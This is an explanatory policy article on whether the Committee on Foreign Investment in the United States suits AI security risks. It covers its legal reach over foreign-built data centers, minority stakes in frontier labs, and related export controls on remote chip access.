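# Debates over whether CFIUS is the right tool for AI and compute security

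## What CFIUS can review and how to judge whether it fits a risk

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a US interagency committee that reviews certain foreign investments for national security risks. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and the heads of eight other departments and White House offices are members. It began with a 1975 executive order. The Congressional Research Service, in *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), describes how Congress then expanded the committee's role. In 1988, amid worry over Japanese purchases of American defense firms, Congress wrote the review process into law. In 2007, after a firm from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six US ports, Congress established the committee itself in statute. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended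 the committee's reviews to some minority stakes and some real estate.

Lawmakers, scholars and lawyers disagree over how far CFIUS should police foreign investment in AI. They argue about new data centers, stakes in frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) and access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Part of the dispute is legal, because CFIUS can act only on a covered transaction, a deal within its jurisdiction. The rest is about whether the foreign investment itself creates the danger.

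### Three routes to a review

CFIUS has long needed three things before it could act: a foreign person (an individual, company or government from abroad, or an entity that one of them controls), a transaction, and a US business involved in it. Its oldest authority also requires that the deal could give the foreign person control. The U.S. Code defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the investor uses it. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, that power can come from a majority of the shares, board seats, special shares, contracts or informal arrangements to act in concert.

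The percentage of shares an investor holds does not alone determine whether it has control. In the regulation's worked examples, which CustomsMobile reprints, an investor with 9 percent of the shares and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives has control. An investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections for minority shareholders does not. Wakely and Indorf (2018) reported in *Managing National Security Risk in an Open Economy* that CFIUS had claimed jurisdiction over a 9.9 percent stake that came with a board observer. They knew this from practice, since both worked at Covington & Burling, a law firm that advises companies on CFIUS cases.

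FIRRMA also lets CFIUS review some foreign stakes that fall short of control. The company must be a "TID U.S. business" (technology, infrastructure and data), and the investor must get at least one of three things: access to material nonpublic technical information; a board or observer seat, or the right to nominate a director; or a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. CFIUS cannot review a passive investment, which brings neither control nor any of these three things. A foreign investor in an American-run investment fund can sit on the fund's advisory committee without triggering review, as long as the investor cannot steer the fund or see nonpublic technical information.

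The infrastructure part of the "TID U.S. business" label covers only companies that perform certain functions for certain kinds of assets. Vorys' *Appendix A to CFIUS Regulations* reproduces the list of assets and the functions that count for each. For example, a company qualifies if it owns or operates an internet network that reaches every other network without paying for the connection. In an example that FindLaw reprints, a company that performs the listed function for a certain alloy is a TID U.S. business, but one that only buys the alloy and resells it to a defense contractor is not. The data part of the label covers, for instance, a credit reporting agency with consumer reports on more than one million people.

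For AI the technology part matters most, and here CFIUS borrows its definition from export controls, the rules on sending or releasing listed technology to foreigners. A "critical technology" is an item on one of the following lists:

- the United States Munitions List of defense articles and services;
- the Commerce Control List, if the control rests on a multilateral regime, regional stability or surreptitious listening;
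- the federal rules on nuclear equipment, materials and technology;
- the federal rules on dangerous biological agents and toxins;
- the "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a 2018 export control law.

When the Commerce Department adds a chip or software to its list for one of the qualifying reasons, any American company that develops it becomes a TID U.S. business, and CFIUS can review minority stakes in that company. Developing an unlisted technology, however capable, does not by itself give a company that status, so the way export controls treat AI models matters a great deal to frontier labs. When a foreign buyer would gain control, such as by buying an entire AI company, CFIUS has jurisdiction even if nothing the company makes is on a list.

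The third route is real estate. CFIUS can review a foreign person's purchase or lease of property at an air or maritime port or close to a military base or other sensitive government site, though single homes and most urban land are exempt. This route covers bare land because no US business has to be involved. Jurisdiction depends on the location. In 2022 Treasury concluded that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese firm's land purchase near an Air Force base in North Dakota, and it has since added bases to the list of covered sites. If a foreign company makes a greenfield investment by building a new facility away from any such site, CFIUS cannot review it, though some members of Congress want to give CFIUS that power.

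Congress also covered changes in an existing investor's rights and deals structured to evade review, but not technology transfer in general. The bill that became FIRRMA would originally have let CFIUS review American companies' contributions of intellectual property to foreign partners, for example in joint ventures. Wakely and Indorf objected that this would duplicate export controls, and the enacted law does not list such contributions as covered transactions. The statute defines "investment" as acquiring equity, including contingent equity, and a foreign customer who rents computing power or pays to use a model acquires no equity.

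### From filing to presidential order

Most filings are voluntary. Proskauer's *Treasury Issues Final CFIUS Rules Implementing FIRRMA* describes two exceptions: certain investments in companies that work on critical technologies, and deals in which an investor with substantial foreign government ownership takes a substantial interest in a TID U.S. business. For the second exception, a voting stake under 10 percent never counts as substantial.

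Companies file voluntarily because clearance brings a "safe harbor," which means CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless, for example, the parties misled it or broke an agreement. A deal that closes without a filing, called a non-notified transaction, stays open to review indefinitely. CFIUS reported that in 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, examined 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 transactions and asked for nine filings.

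The parties can file a short form called a declaration, which should generally be no longer than five pages. CFIUS then has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone, or start its own review. A full notice begins a 45-day review. A 45-day investigation normally follows if a security risk remains unresolved, if the deal would give control to a foreign government, or if it would give a foreigner control of critical infrastructure. The investigation can be extended by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.

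Reviews can take longer than these deadlines suggest. The clock stops when Congress fails to fund the government, and funding lapses delayed active cases by more than 120 days in total. Parties who need more time can also withdraw their notice, with CFIUS's permission, and file again.

During this period CFIUS may negotiate or impose mitigation, meaning conditions that reduce the risk enough for the deal to proceed. Typical conditions limit who may see certain technology, or require the parties to separate computer networks, keep facilities in the United States or get government approval before moving data to another location. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 such agreements and conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. If mitigation can't reduce the risk enough, the parties can abandon the deal or CFIUS can refer it to the President. Only the President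 can prohibit a deal, and he or she has 15 days to announce a decision.

### How often CFIUS intervenes

The Congressional Research Service's figures for 2024 and CFIUS's own for 2025 are close to each other.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total filings | 325 | 347 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Investigations | 116 | 114 |
| Notices with mitigation measures | 25 | 25 |
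| Deals abandoned over security concerns | 7 | 7 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |

Filings outnumber deals because a notice that is withdrawn and refiled counts twice. In 2025, parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51. Of the 25 cases counted as mitigation that year, CFIUS cleared the deal under a mitigation agreement or order in only 15. Others involved temporary safeguards or conditions on deals the parties were already abandoning.

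By April 2026, presidents had prohibited 11 transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service, though two of those orders (against the Chinese company ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly and Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel) were never enforced. Four of the 11 transactions involved semiconductor companies, and none involved an AI developer. The total understates CFIUS's influence because parties who expect a prohibition usually abandon the deal first. The published tables don't show how much of the caseload involves AI, because they sort companies by industry codes that have no entry for it. The nearest category, which covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, had six notices and two declarations in 2025.

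### Policy and staffing since 2025

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 21, 2025 aimed to keep the country open to foreign capital and to strengthen CFIUS against new threats, two goals that are in tension. It called for a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries, and Treasury began testing it that year as the Known Investor Program.

Law firms interpreted the first year's results differently. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) linked a fall in mitigation agreements to the policy's goal of faster investment, but acknowledged that funding lapses had contributed. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) emphasized a rise in withdrawals and abandonments. Withdrawals during investigations rose from 49 to 58, but the official count of deals abandoned over security concerns stayed at seven. A single year that included a long shutdown is weak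 evidence for either interpretation.

CFIUS has meanwhile been hiring technical experts. Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis in 2025, with scientists, engineers and data specialists. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury assistant secretary who runs CFIUS, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that he would double the research team, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026). He wants PhD-level experts in fields including AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. He also acknowledged that greenfield investments were under evaluation.

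At an AI conference in Washington in June, Pilkerton said that AI was "top of mind for us", that it was entering almost every product, and that it was hard to treat as a technology on its own (MLex, 2026). He asked whether biotechnology models trained on personal data could serve "nefarious" ends, and he counted data centers and the structures around them as a source of risk separate from the models. None of this changed what CFIUS may review. Better experts can recognize a dangerous deal sooner, but a rental contract or a new building would still not be a covered transaction.

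CFIUS deals only with investment coming into the country. A separate Treasury program, in force since January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) is a proposed rule for that program under a December 2025 statute.

### Four questions for judging fit

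Before CFIUS imposes conditions or sends a case to the President, it must analyze the risk in three parts. Threat is whether the investor has the ability or intent to do harm. Vulnerability is any weakness in the American business that could damage national security. Consequence is the harm that would follow if the investor exploited that weakness. A hostile buyer may pose little risk if the company has nothing worth exploiting, and so may a trusted buyer of a sensitive company.

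The President must make two more findings to prohibit a deal. There must be credible evidence that the foreign investor "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", and other laws must, in the President's judgment, fail to provide "adequate and appropriate authority". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the President wide economic powers in a declared emergency, does not count among those other laws. The President may therefore block a deal under the CFIUS statute even if IEEPA would provide adequate authority, but not if export controls would. Courts cannot review these findings, so the rule depends heavily on officials applying it in good faith.

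While Congress was debating the 2018 bill, Wakely and Indorf proposed six principles for reform. They wanted CFIUS to interfere with commerce no more than security requires, keep economic goals out of its reviews, give investors legal certainty, prefer mitigation to prohibition, address only risks from foreign control, and work with allies instead of claiming jurisdiction abroad. Congress did not follow them on control, and let CFIUS review minority stakes too. Even so, their principles and the statute together suggest four questions to ask about any proposal that CFIUS handle an AI risk.

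One test of whether CFIUS fits a risk is whether the risk comes from the investor's rights. CFIUS may impose conditions only for a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction", and Wakely and Indorf likewise limit its role to the additional risk that a deal brings. The risk from a board seat that exposes a lab's unpublished methods easily meets this test. A weakness in the lab's security that any hacker could exploit meets it only if the investor's position makes the weakness worse.

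One way to judge whether CFIUS fits a risk is to ask whether the risk would remain if the deal were blocked. Wakely and Indorf point out that a foreign company that cannot buy an American business may instead license its technology, hire its key staff or cooperate with it informally. They also describe an American software company that has government customers and does part of its development in China. A foreign buyer offers to move all of that work to the United States under strict audits. Blocking the purchase would leave the work in China, and so might leave the United States less secure than approving it. But a deal should not be approved just because some of the risk would remain without it, since a board seat may be a much easier way to learn a company's methods than recruiting one of its engineers.

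One test of whether CFIUS fits a risk is whether another law already covers that risk. The President must consider this before prohibiting a deal. Congress also had in mind how CFIUS and export controls divide the work in 2018, when its findings, which UNCTAD reproduces, called for modernizing both. But an existing law is not always adequate. Export controls apply to listed items, and an investor may learn valuable information that no list covers.

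Is the burden of a restriction proportionate to the risk? This question has the weakest basis in the statute, under which mitigation must be effective, verifiable and possible to monitor. Wakely and Indorf take the idea of proportionality from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose guidelines advise governments to restrict investment no more than security requires. Their firm's clients stand to gain from a restrained CFIUS, which is a reason to check the pair's estimates of the harm from wider review, but not to ignore that harm. A modest risk may justify keeping an investor out of a lab's technical meetings but not blocking the investment.

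## Whether CFIUS should review new foreign-built data centers

CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of a U.S. data center, but in most places it cannot review the construction of a new one, which counts as a greenfield investment. A section of the CFIUS regulations, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, gives the example of a foreign company that arranges its own financing, builds a plant, buys supplies and technology, hires staff and sets up a new subsidiary. That company "will not have acquired a U.S. business", so CFIUS has no change of control to review.

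Congress deliberately left greenfield projects, in which a foreign investor builds a new facility, out of CFIUS's authority. In the Atlantic Council's *China's ability to buy US land near military bases*, the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who worked on CFIUS cases in 2019 and 2020, writes that since 1975 people have called for CFIUS to review these projects, and that lawmakers declined each time they revised the law. They did not want CFIUS to become a protectionist tool, and most economists think new facilities do more for growth than changes of ownership. Of the 25 OECD countries that screened foreign investment in 2023, 18 did not review greenfield projects.

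### Which projects CFIUS can reach

| What the foreign company does | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| Builds on empty land | No, unless the land is at a covered port or near a listed site |
| Buys a half-built site with permits, power contracts and staff | Probably |
| Invests in a US data center company | Yes if it gains control; otherwise only for some companies |
| Builds near a listed military base | Yes, as a real estate transaction |
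| Only rents computing power | No |

A half-built data center is hard to classify because the regulations have no example of one, though their other examples offer rough guidance. In one, a foreign buyer of an empty warehouse does not acquire a US business, but CFIUS can review the deal if the buyer also takes over the warehouse's personnel, customer list, equipment and inventory software. In another, a start-up qualifies as a US business after doing little more than incorporating, hiring people, writing business plans, seeking financing and renting an office. A developer with employees, permits and a signed power contract therefore appears to be a US business even before its servers are running. A purchase of only the land and the concrete shell probably falls outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, unless the parties left the other assets out of the deal to evade review.

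CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American data center company. It can review a minority stake without control only if the company is a TID U.S. business, and few data centers qualify through the infrastructure list. The list that Vorys reproduces includes a data center only if it shares a site with a landing point for undersea internet cables, so even a giant AI training campus inland is not on it. *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, identifies two other ways to qualify: developing critical technology, such as export-controlled hardware or AI systems, and holding sensitive personal data on Americans. An operator that only buys controlled chips and rents them out does not develop them, so it would probably have to qualify through its data.

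Some European governments use a data center's size to decide which investments to review. Gao (2026), in *算力即控制权* ("Computing Power Is Control"), reports that the Netherlands requires a filing when anyone acquires 30 percent or more of the votes in a data center of at least 50 megawatts. German officials may review investments in data centers as small as 3.5 megawatts. Treasury or Congress could adopt a similar threshold for minority stakes in American data center companies without giving CFIUS any power over new construction.

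CFIUS can review construction on empty land only if the location falls under its real estate power. That power covers purchases, leases and concessions to use land, under the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020). The distance limit is one mile for most listed military sites and about 100 miles for the most sensitive ones. CFIUS cannot review rentals of computing power at any scale, because the renter acquires neither land nor equity.

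### Two land deals near Air Force bases

Whether CFIUS can review a greenfield project can depend on whether a nearby military base is on its list. In 2022, it could not review a land purchase in North Dakota by Fufeng, a Chinese company that planned a greenfield project on farmland about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base. The base was not on the list, and local politicians acted on their own. Stafford, Copp and Hussein (2023) reported in *US to control land sales to foreigners near 8 military bases* that the government proposed in May 2023 to review foreign purchases within 100 miles of eight bases, including Grand Forks.

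The other project resembled a data center much more closely. MineOne, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and reportedly owned by Chinese nationals, worked with American partners to acquire land within a mile of an Air Force base in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that houses 150 nuclear missiles. It then filled the site with computers for mining cryptocurrency. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a public tip, according to *Deconstructing Biden’s Prohibition of a Wyoming Real Estate Transaction*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The tip reportedly came from Microsoft, which runs a data center nearby.

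In May 2024, almost two years after the purchase, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land within 120 days and remove its equipment within 90. CFIUS had concluded that some of the specialized foreign equipment could help with surveillance. CSIS points out that CFIUS would have had no jurisdiction if the land had been a mile farther from the base.

Supporters of wider review can fairly cite both cases as evidence of gaps. But the danger in each came from being close to a base, which the government could address by adding bases to the list. Neither case shows that a foreign-built data center would be dangerous in an industrial park hundreds of miles from anything secret.

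### Why supporters want new construction covered

Senator Bernie Moreno's PROTECT Act (S. 1388), introduced in April 2025, would cover that industrial park. According to a summary on Congress.wiki (2025), the bill would let CFIUS review new projects and investments in existing sites when they come from "foreign countries of concern". The parties would have to file a declaration. The bill would apply to battery factories as well as data centers.

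The argument for a law of this kind runs as follows:

1. A hostile owner could use a data center to harm national security.
2. The danger is the same whether the owner bought the facility or built it.
3. CFIUS can review the purchase but usually not the construction.
4. An adversary who expects to fail a review can therefore build instead.
5. Congress should close the gap by letting CFIUS review construction.

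A hostile owner could use a data center to do harm. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that data centers concentrate sensitive data, house advanced chips and depend on control systems that an attacker can manipulate. The owner decides who enters the building and who maintains the cooling, and could cut off service in a crisis.

Bought and built facilities pose partly different dangers. The buyer of a working data center gets its customers and contracts on the first day, and perhaps access to data already on the machines. A builder starts with empty racks and has to attract customers, but chooses every server, cooling unit and piece of management software. The purchase is therefore more urgent if the worry is access to hospital records, though construction may be worse if the worry is hidden surveillance equipment.

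CFIUS's jurisdiction has a gap for new foreign-built data centers, and a small difference can decide whether a deal falls into it. For example, whether CFIUS can review the purchase of a half-built site may depend on whether employees come with it.

It is much less clear that adversaries are using the gap. Jonathan Samford of the Global Business Alliance, which lobbies for foreign companies in America, testified at a July 2025 hearing that China accounted for less than 1 percent of foreign direct investment in the United States (House Financial Services Committee, *U.S. Policy on Investment Security*, 2025). Brian Reissaus, the senior career official at CFIUS from 2018 to 2023 and now an adviser at the law firm Freshfields, called Chinese investment "negligible". He said that CFIUS was facing a growing number of risky deals outside its jurisdiction in 2018, but that this was no longer the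 case.

If Chinese companies were exploiting a gap in review on a large scale, they would presumably be investing more than this. But national totals are of little use for assessing a company like MineOne, with its offshore registration and American partners, and a spy agency might need only one well-placed building.

Members of Congress have kept raising the subject. Warren Davidson, who chaired the July hearing, quoted the pledge in the America First Investment Policy to "strengthen CFIUS' authority over greenfield investments", but then asked about tariffs. Debevoise & Plimpton reported that some members at the January 2026 hearing worried that greenfield projects could escape review while posing security risks, especially when foreign adversaries were behind them.

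### Objections to a wider power

When Treasury proposed extending CFIUS's real estate power to land near more bases in 2024, some people wanted CFIUS to use that power against a battery plant that the Chinese-owned company Gotion was developing in Michigan. Bauerle Danzman argued in her Atlantic Council article that this would not work. Gotion had bought the land before the proposed change. More importantly, the real estate power covers only dangers that come from being on a particular piece of land, such as spying on a nearby base, regardless of whether the owner develops advanced technology there or grows vegetables. The plant was within 100 miles of a National Guard base that trains with Taiwan's military, but she saw no clear sign that the terrain would help anyone at the plant gather intelligence.

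The MineOne order is consistent with her reading, since the equipment on that site mattered mainly because it was close to the missiles. Her argument shows that CFIUS should not stretch its present power to cover data centers in general, but it leaves open whether Congress should create a new power. Supporters of S. 1388 could cite it as proof that they need a new law. Bauerle Danzman opposes a broad expansion for other reasons. At the July 2025 hearing, she urged Congress to keep CFIUS to a narrow set of clear security concerns, arguing that overregulation would reduce jobs and innovation.

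If CFIUS blocks a new data center, the facility may also never be built, whereas a working data center whose sale is blocked keeps running under its old owner. The investment at stake can be large. Gao reports that, under a 2025 announcement by the United States and Saudi Arabia, the Saudi company DataVolt would invest about $20 billion in American AI data centers and related energy infrastructure. But the loss from blocking a project would often be smaller than its budget, because another developer might take over the site and its power connection. ArentFox Schiff puts projected investment in US data centers at about $1 trillion over five years, so other developers should be easy to find.

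A wider power would also add to CFIUS's caseload. Reissaus warned that new jurisdiction would mostly affect harmless investors, because there is so little Chinese investment, and would leave CFIUS less time for each case. He noted that companies withdrew and refiled record numbers of notices from 2021 to 2023, after Chinese investment had dropped, and inferred that allied investors were facing more of the delays. His firm advises such investors, but the concern is reasonable for a body that handled 347 filings in 2025. Supporters can reply that Treasury is hiring more experts and that a five-page declaration is quick to read. That reply is more convincing for a power limited to a few countries than for one that covers every new Japanese or Canadian factory.

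### Rules that apply whoever owns the site

The most serious objection is that many of the dangers have little to do with who owns the building. WilmerHale lists suppliers, vendor connections and customers as sources of risk alongside investors. An American-owned data center may use cooling controls that a foreign vendor can update remotely, or rent servers to a hostile customer. CFIUS review of foreign builders would not address either risk.

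Other rules can address at least some of the risks from new foreign-built data centers. The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts access by countries of concern to bulk personal data and government-related data, including through vendor, employment or investment agreements. Rules on equipment are less developed. The Commerce Department can restrict information technology from countries of concern, and it had indicated that it was preparing a rule for data centers. By June 2026 it had not issued a draft, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026).

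In July 2026 the House passed a defense bill with a narrower measure, which would bar companies that lease military land from running data center equipment containing certain foreign-made chips and circuit boards. The Army warned that this could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). So equipment rules can also deter construction, including by American companies.

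Ownership still matters when a rule depends on the operator's honesty. A hostile owner could hide a device in a rack of approved servers or cut the power during a war, and inspectors might find out too late. These are the risks that a review of investors is suited to address.

Some states already restrict foreign ownership of data centers. ArentFox Schiff reports that Florida has barred public electric utilities since July 2026 from knowingly supplying large facilities that "foreign entities of concern" own or control, and that Arkansas bars certain foreign parties from controlling data centers. Both laws can stop a new project that CFIUS can't review, but they are flat bans, with no assessment of the particular investor or site.

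### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

Access to chips matters more for training AI models than owning the building that holds them. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced American chips can rent them in another country. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes how Singapore-based Megaspeed has supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

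In response, the Commerce Department issued an export control. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several linked sites, because the rule adds those sites together.

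The rule also covers data centers that take on such customers after their chips arrive. Data centers already serving such customers had 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

The license requirement depends on who uses the computing power. A data center in Malaysia that serves a Chinese AI lab above the threshold is covered whether its owner is Malaysian, Saudi or American. Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Treasury is the department most familiar with investment review, yet it chose a control on customers for this problem.

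The rule probably does not cover data centers inside the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip sold and installed in Virginia has not been exported. A Chinese company that rents computing power there would then be outside both the rule and CFIUS's jurisdiction. Letting CFIUS stop the same company from building its own data center in Virginia would not help much, because the company could rent from an American one instead. A bill by Representative Michael Lawler would address the rental directly by extending export controls to remote access. Tang reports that the bill has passed the House.

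### Countries of concern or all investors

A review limited to countries of concern, as in S. 1388, would probably produce few filings, since so little investment comes from China. The main difficulty would be identifying the real owner. Debevoise & Plimpton noted that members at the January 2026 hearing raised the problem of anonymous shell companies and complex ownership chains, and MineOne is one example. A law based only on where the builder is registered would be easy to avoid, so it would need to count indirect owners. CFIUS would still have to search for projects that nobody declared.

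Reviewing all foreign investors would make hidden owners somewhat easier to spot, since every builder would have to disclose its owners. It would also let CFIUS examine projects such as DataVolt's, which a review limited to a list of adversary countries would probably not cover. But according to Samford, about 75 percent of foreign investment in the United States comes from eight countries, all of which he described as longtime friends and allies. Their companies would have to file most of the new paperwork. The United States would also be going against the advice it has given other governments for years, to screen only investments in existing businesses.

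The narrower review is easier to defend, especially if Congress limits it to large data centers and excludes ordinary factories. Even then, CFIUS might exercise little judgment. Bauerle Danzman found it "very hard to imagine" CFIUS clearing any Chinese real estate deal within its jurisdiction, and officials would probably be just as cautious about a large Chinese data center. If they would refuse every project, a published ban would cost less and be clearer to investors. Case-by-case review is worthwhile only if CFIUS would approve some projects, perhaps a small server hall for a Chinese manufacturer's own American factory.

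## Foreign stakes in frontier labs and access to model weights

A foreign investor in a frontier lab may want a share of the profits, influence over the lab's decisions, or access to its technology. Shares alone provide only the profits, while influence and access depend on what else the investor negotiates, as does CFIUS's power over minority stakes.

The CFIUS regulations define influence broadly. In the text CustomsMobile reprints, an investor is involved in a decision if it can advise the people making it, even if it never does. Decisions about research budgets, corporate strategy and cybersecurity can all qualify if they concern critical technology, sensitive data or listed infrastructure. The regulations define technical information much more narrowly, covering only what someone would need to make a critical technology, or nonpublic knowledge of how listed infrastructure works. Financial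 results don't count, and neither does a bare notice that a company has finished a prototype.

### A state fund buys into a lab

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government buys shares in an American frontier lab that is a TID U.S. business.

| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of the shares, no other rights | No | No |
| 3% and a board observer seat | Yes | Only if the lab makes critical technology that it would need US permission to export to the fund |
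| 25% of the votes | Yes, if the stake brings control, a seat or another qualifying right | Yes, if CFIUS can review it |

The rules exclude a passive holding of 10 percent or less from control reviews, whatever it costs. A passive 3 percent stake in a lab worth $1 trillion would be excluded even though it would cost $30 billion.

CFIUS can review a foreign fund's stake of any size in a lab if it comes with an observer seat. If the fund already owns its shares and the lab later offers it a seat, CFIUS can review that change in rights. Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file if the lab would need US export authorization to send its critical technology to the fund, and most license exceptions don't remove that requirement. One example in the regulation suggests that a 4 percent stake with an observer seat may not require a filing because of the industries the technology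 serves, but Treasury has since dropped that industry test.

A large state-backed stake can require a filing even if the lab makes no critical technology. Treasury set the threshold well above Congress's 10 percent minimum. Under eCFR's *Substantial interest*, this requirement applies only when the investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in the American business and a single foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the investor.

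Small differences in the ownership chain can determine whether a filing is required. If a government owns 75 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of the fund, the regulation treats the government as holding 75 percent of the fund. If the company owns only 49 percent, the figure falls to 36.75 percent and the duty to file no longer applies. If a general partner runs the fund, only the government's share of the general partner counts, so a government could supply nearly all the money without reaching the threshold. CFIUS could still review such a stake if it found out about it.

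### Whether users' data makes a lab a TID U.S. business

If a lab is not a TID U.S. business, CFIUS can review a foreign stake only if it brings control, so it cannot review one that brings only an observer seat. Most large labs probably qualify as TID U.S. businesses because of the user data they hold. A company qualifies if, for example, it has held identifiable health data on more than one million people, including Americans, within the past year.

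People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and CFIUS's list of sensitive personal data includes both health data and data on financial distress. Chatbot conversations don't qualify automatically, because private messages count only if they pass between users of a service whose main purposes include connecting people. A lab with tens of millions of American users very likely holds health or financial distress data on more than a million of them, which is the usual threshold. That threshold doesn't apply to a lab that tailors a product to the military or the intelligence agencies.

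The rules leave an odd gap when a lab qualifies through its data but its models are not a critical technology. CFIUS could review an investor's observer seat at the lab. If the investor instead negotiated only the right to study how the lab trains its models, CFIUS could not review the deal, because those training methods are not "technical information" under the rules. The investor would also have to gain control or a say over the data.

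### Gulf and Chinese money in the labs

Abu Dhabi's government owns part of Anthropic. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses the company of a double standard because its May 2026 policy paper urged democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI without mentioning this shareholder. The stake would become a matter for CFIUS only if the shares came with one of the rights that allow a review.

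Gulf states have also invested in Anthropic's rivals. MGX, an AI fund backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024 and xAI's that December. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the xAI round too.

CFIUS's record on Gulf money is mixed. Massey (2025) reports in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that CFIUS found it had no jurisdiction over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, in which a Saudi prince was an investor, because Musk is a US citizen. xAI later bought the company. But Massey also describes how the Biden administration forced the Saudi oil company Aramco's venture fund, which had ties to China, to sell its shares in an AI chip start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

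The most serious allegation about a lab's owners is that Chinese investors secretly put tens of millions of dollars into SpaceX. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about reports of these investments on February 5, 2026, the same week SpaceX announced that it would acquire xAI. Warren's office (2026) said in a press release about the letter that one SpaceX investor had admitted routing money from China through the Caribbean to buy shares. The office acknowledged that nobody outside SpaceX knows how much of the company Chinese investors own, and that nothing indicates their stakes are big enough to influence how it is run.

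Tens of millions of dollars would buy a tiny fraction of SpaceX. The senators worried that the investors could get nonpublic information, such as details of contracts or the supply chain. Even that access might not give CFIUS jurisdiction, since a list of suppliers is not necessarily needed to build a rocket. Secrecy alone would not give CFIUS jurisdiction either. It can review a deal structured to evade its rules, but a hidden passive stake does not evade them if the investors could have bought it openly without review. The Pentagon's rules on foreign ownership of contractors, which the senators also cited, are a better fit for small hidden stakes.

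### Shares without control at Anthropic

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how little power an owner may get. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that the seven founders want the extra votes because they own roughly equal, modest stakes, which would give them little say once public shareholders arrived.

The planned shares would give the founders extra votes. Public shareholders would not choose the board either, because a long-term trust controls its membership.

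Suppose the founders' shares carried half of all votes and the other half were spread evenly across the remaining shares. A state fund that owned a quarter of the remaining shares would cast 12.5 percent of all votes, and it would need half of those shares to cast 25 percent. Buying shares on the open market would therefore be a very expensive way to gain influence over Anthropic.

The structure does not rule out influence by contract. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign fund with 7 percent of a company's shares controls the company because it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. If the founders lost their extra votes, the fund's share of the vote could nearly double without it buying more shares. CFIUS can review a change in an investor's rights, but it is unclear whether that power covers a change caused by another shareholder losing votes.

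### Leverage without rights

Some critics think that a focus on investors' formal rights overlooks the influence that large investments could bring. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Elly Rostoum notes that foreign governments account for $5.3 trillion of the $10.5 trillion in investment pledged to the United States since 2025. The United Arab Emirates alone has promised $1.4 trillion. Rostoum worries that such capital could influence the governance of companies whose models now help the military choose targets and analyze intelligence.

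Frontier labs raise money repeatedly, so an executive who hopes a foreign government's fund will invest again may avoid offending that government, even if the fund never asks for a board seat.

Good evidence that this happens is harder to find. The pledges cover chip factories and power plants as well as AI, and some may never materialize. Anthropic's policy paper doesn't mention Abu Dhabi, which is consistent with such leverage, but a paper about competition with China might have left out a friendly Gulf state anyway. Anthropic has also refused a powerful customer, the Pentagon, which blacklisted the company after it would not drop its limits on military uses of its models.

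Supporters of accepting foreign investment argue that it pays for American labs' chips and data centers without giving investors access to the labs' technology. Rostoum accepts part of this argument, noting that the law may bar a company from sharing controlled technology with its foreign owners, but regards reliance on foreign capital as a political choice in a country as rich as the United States.

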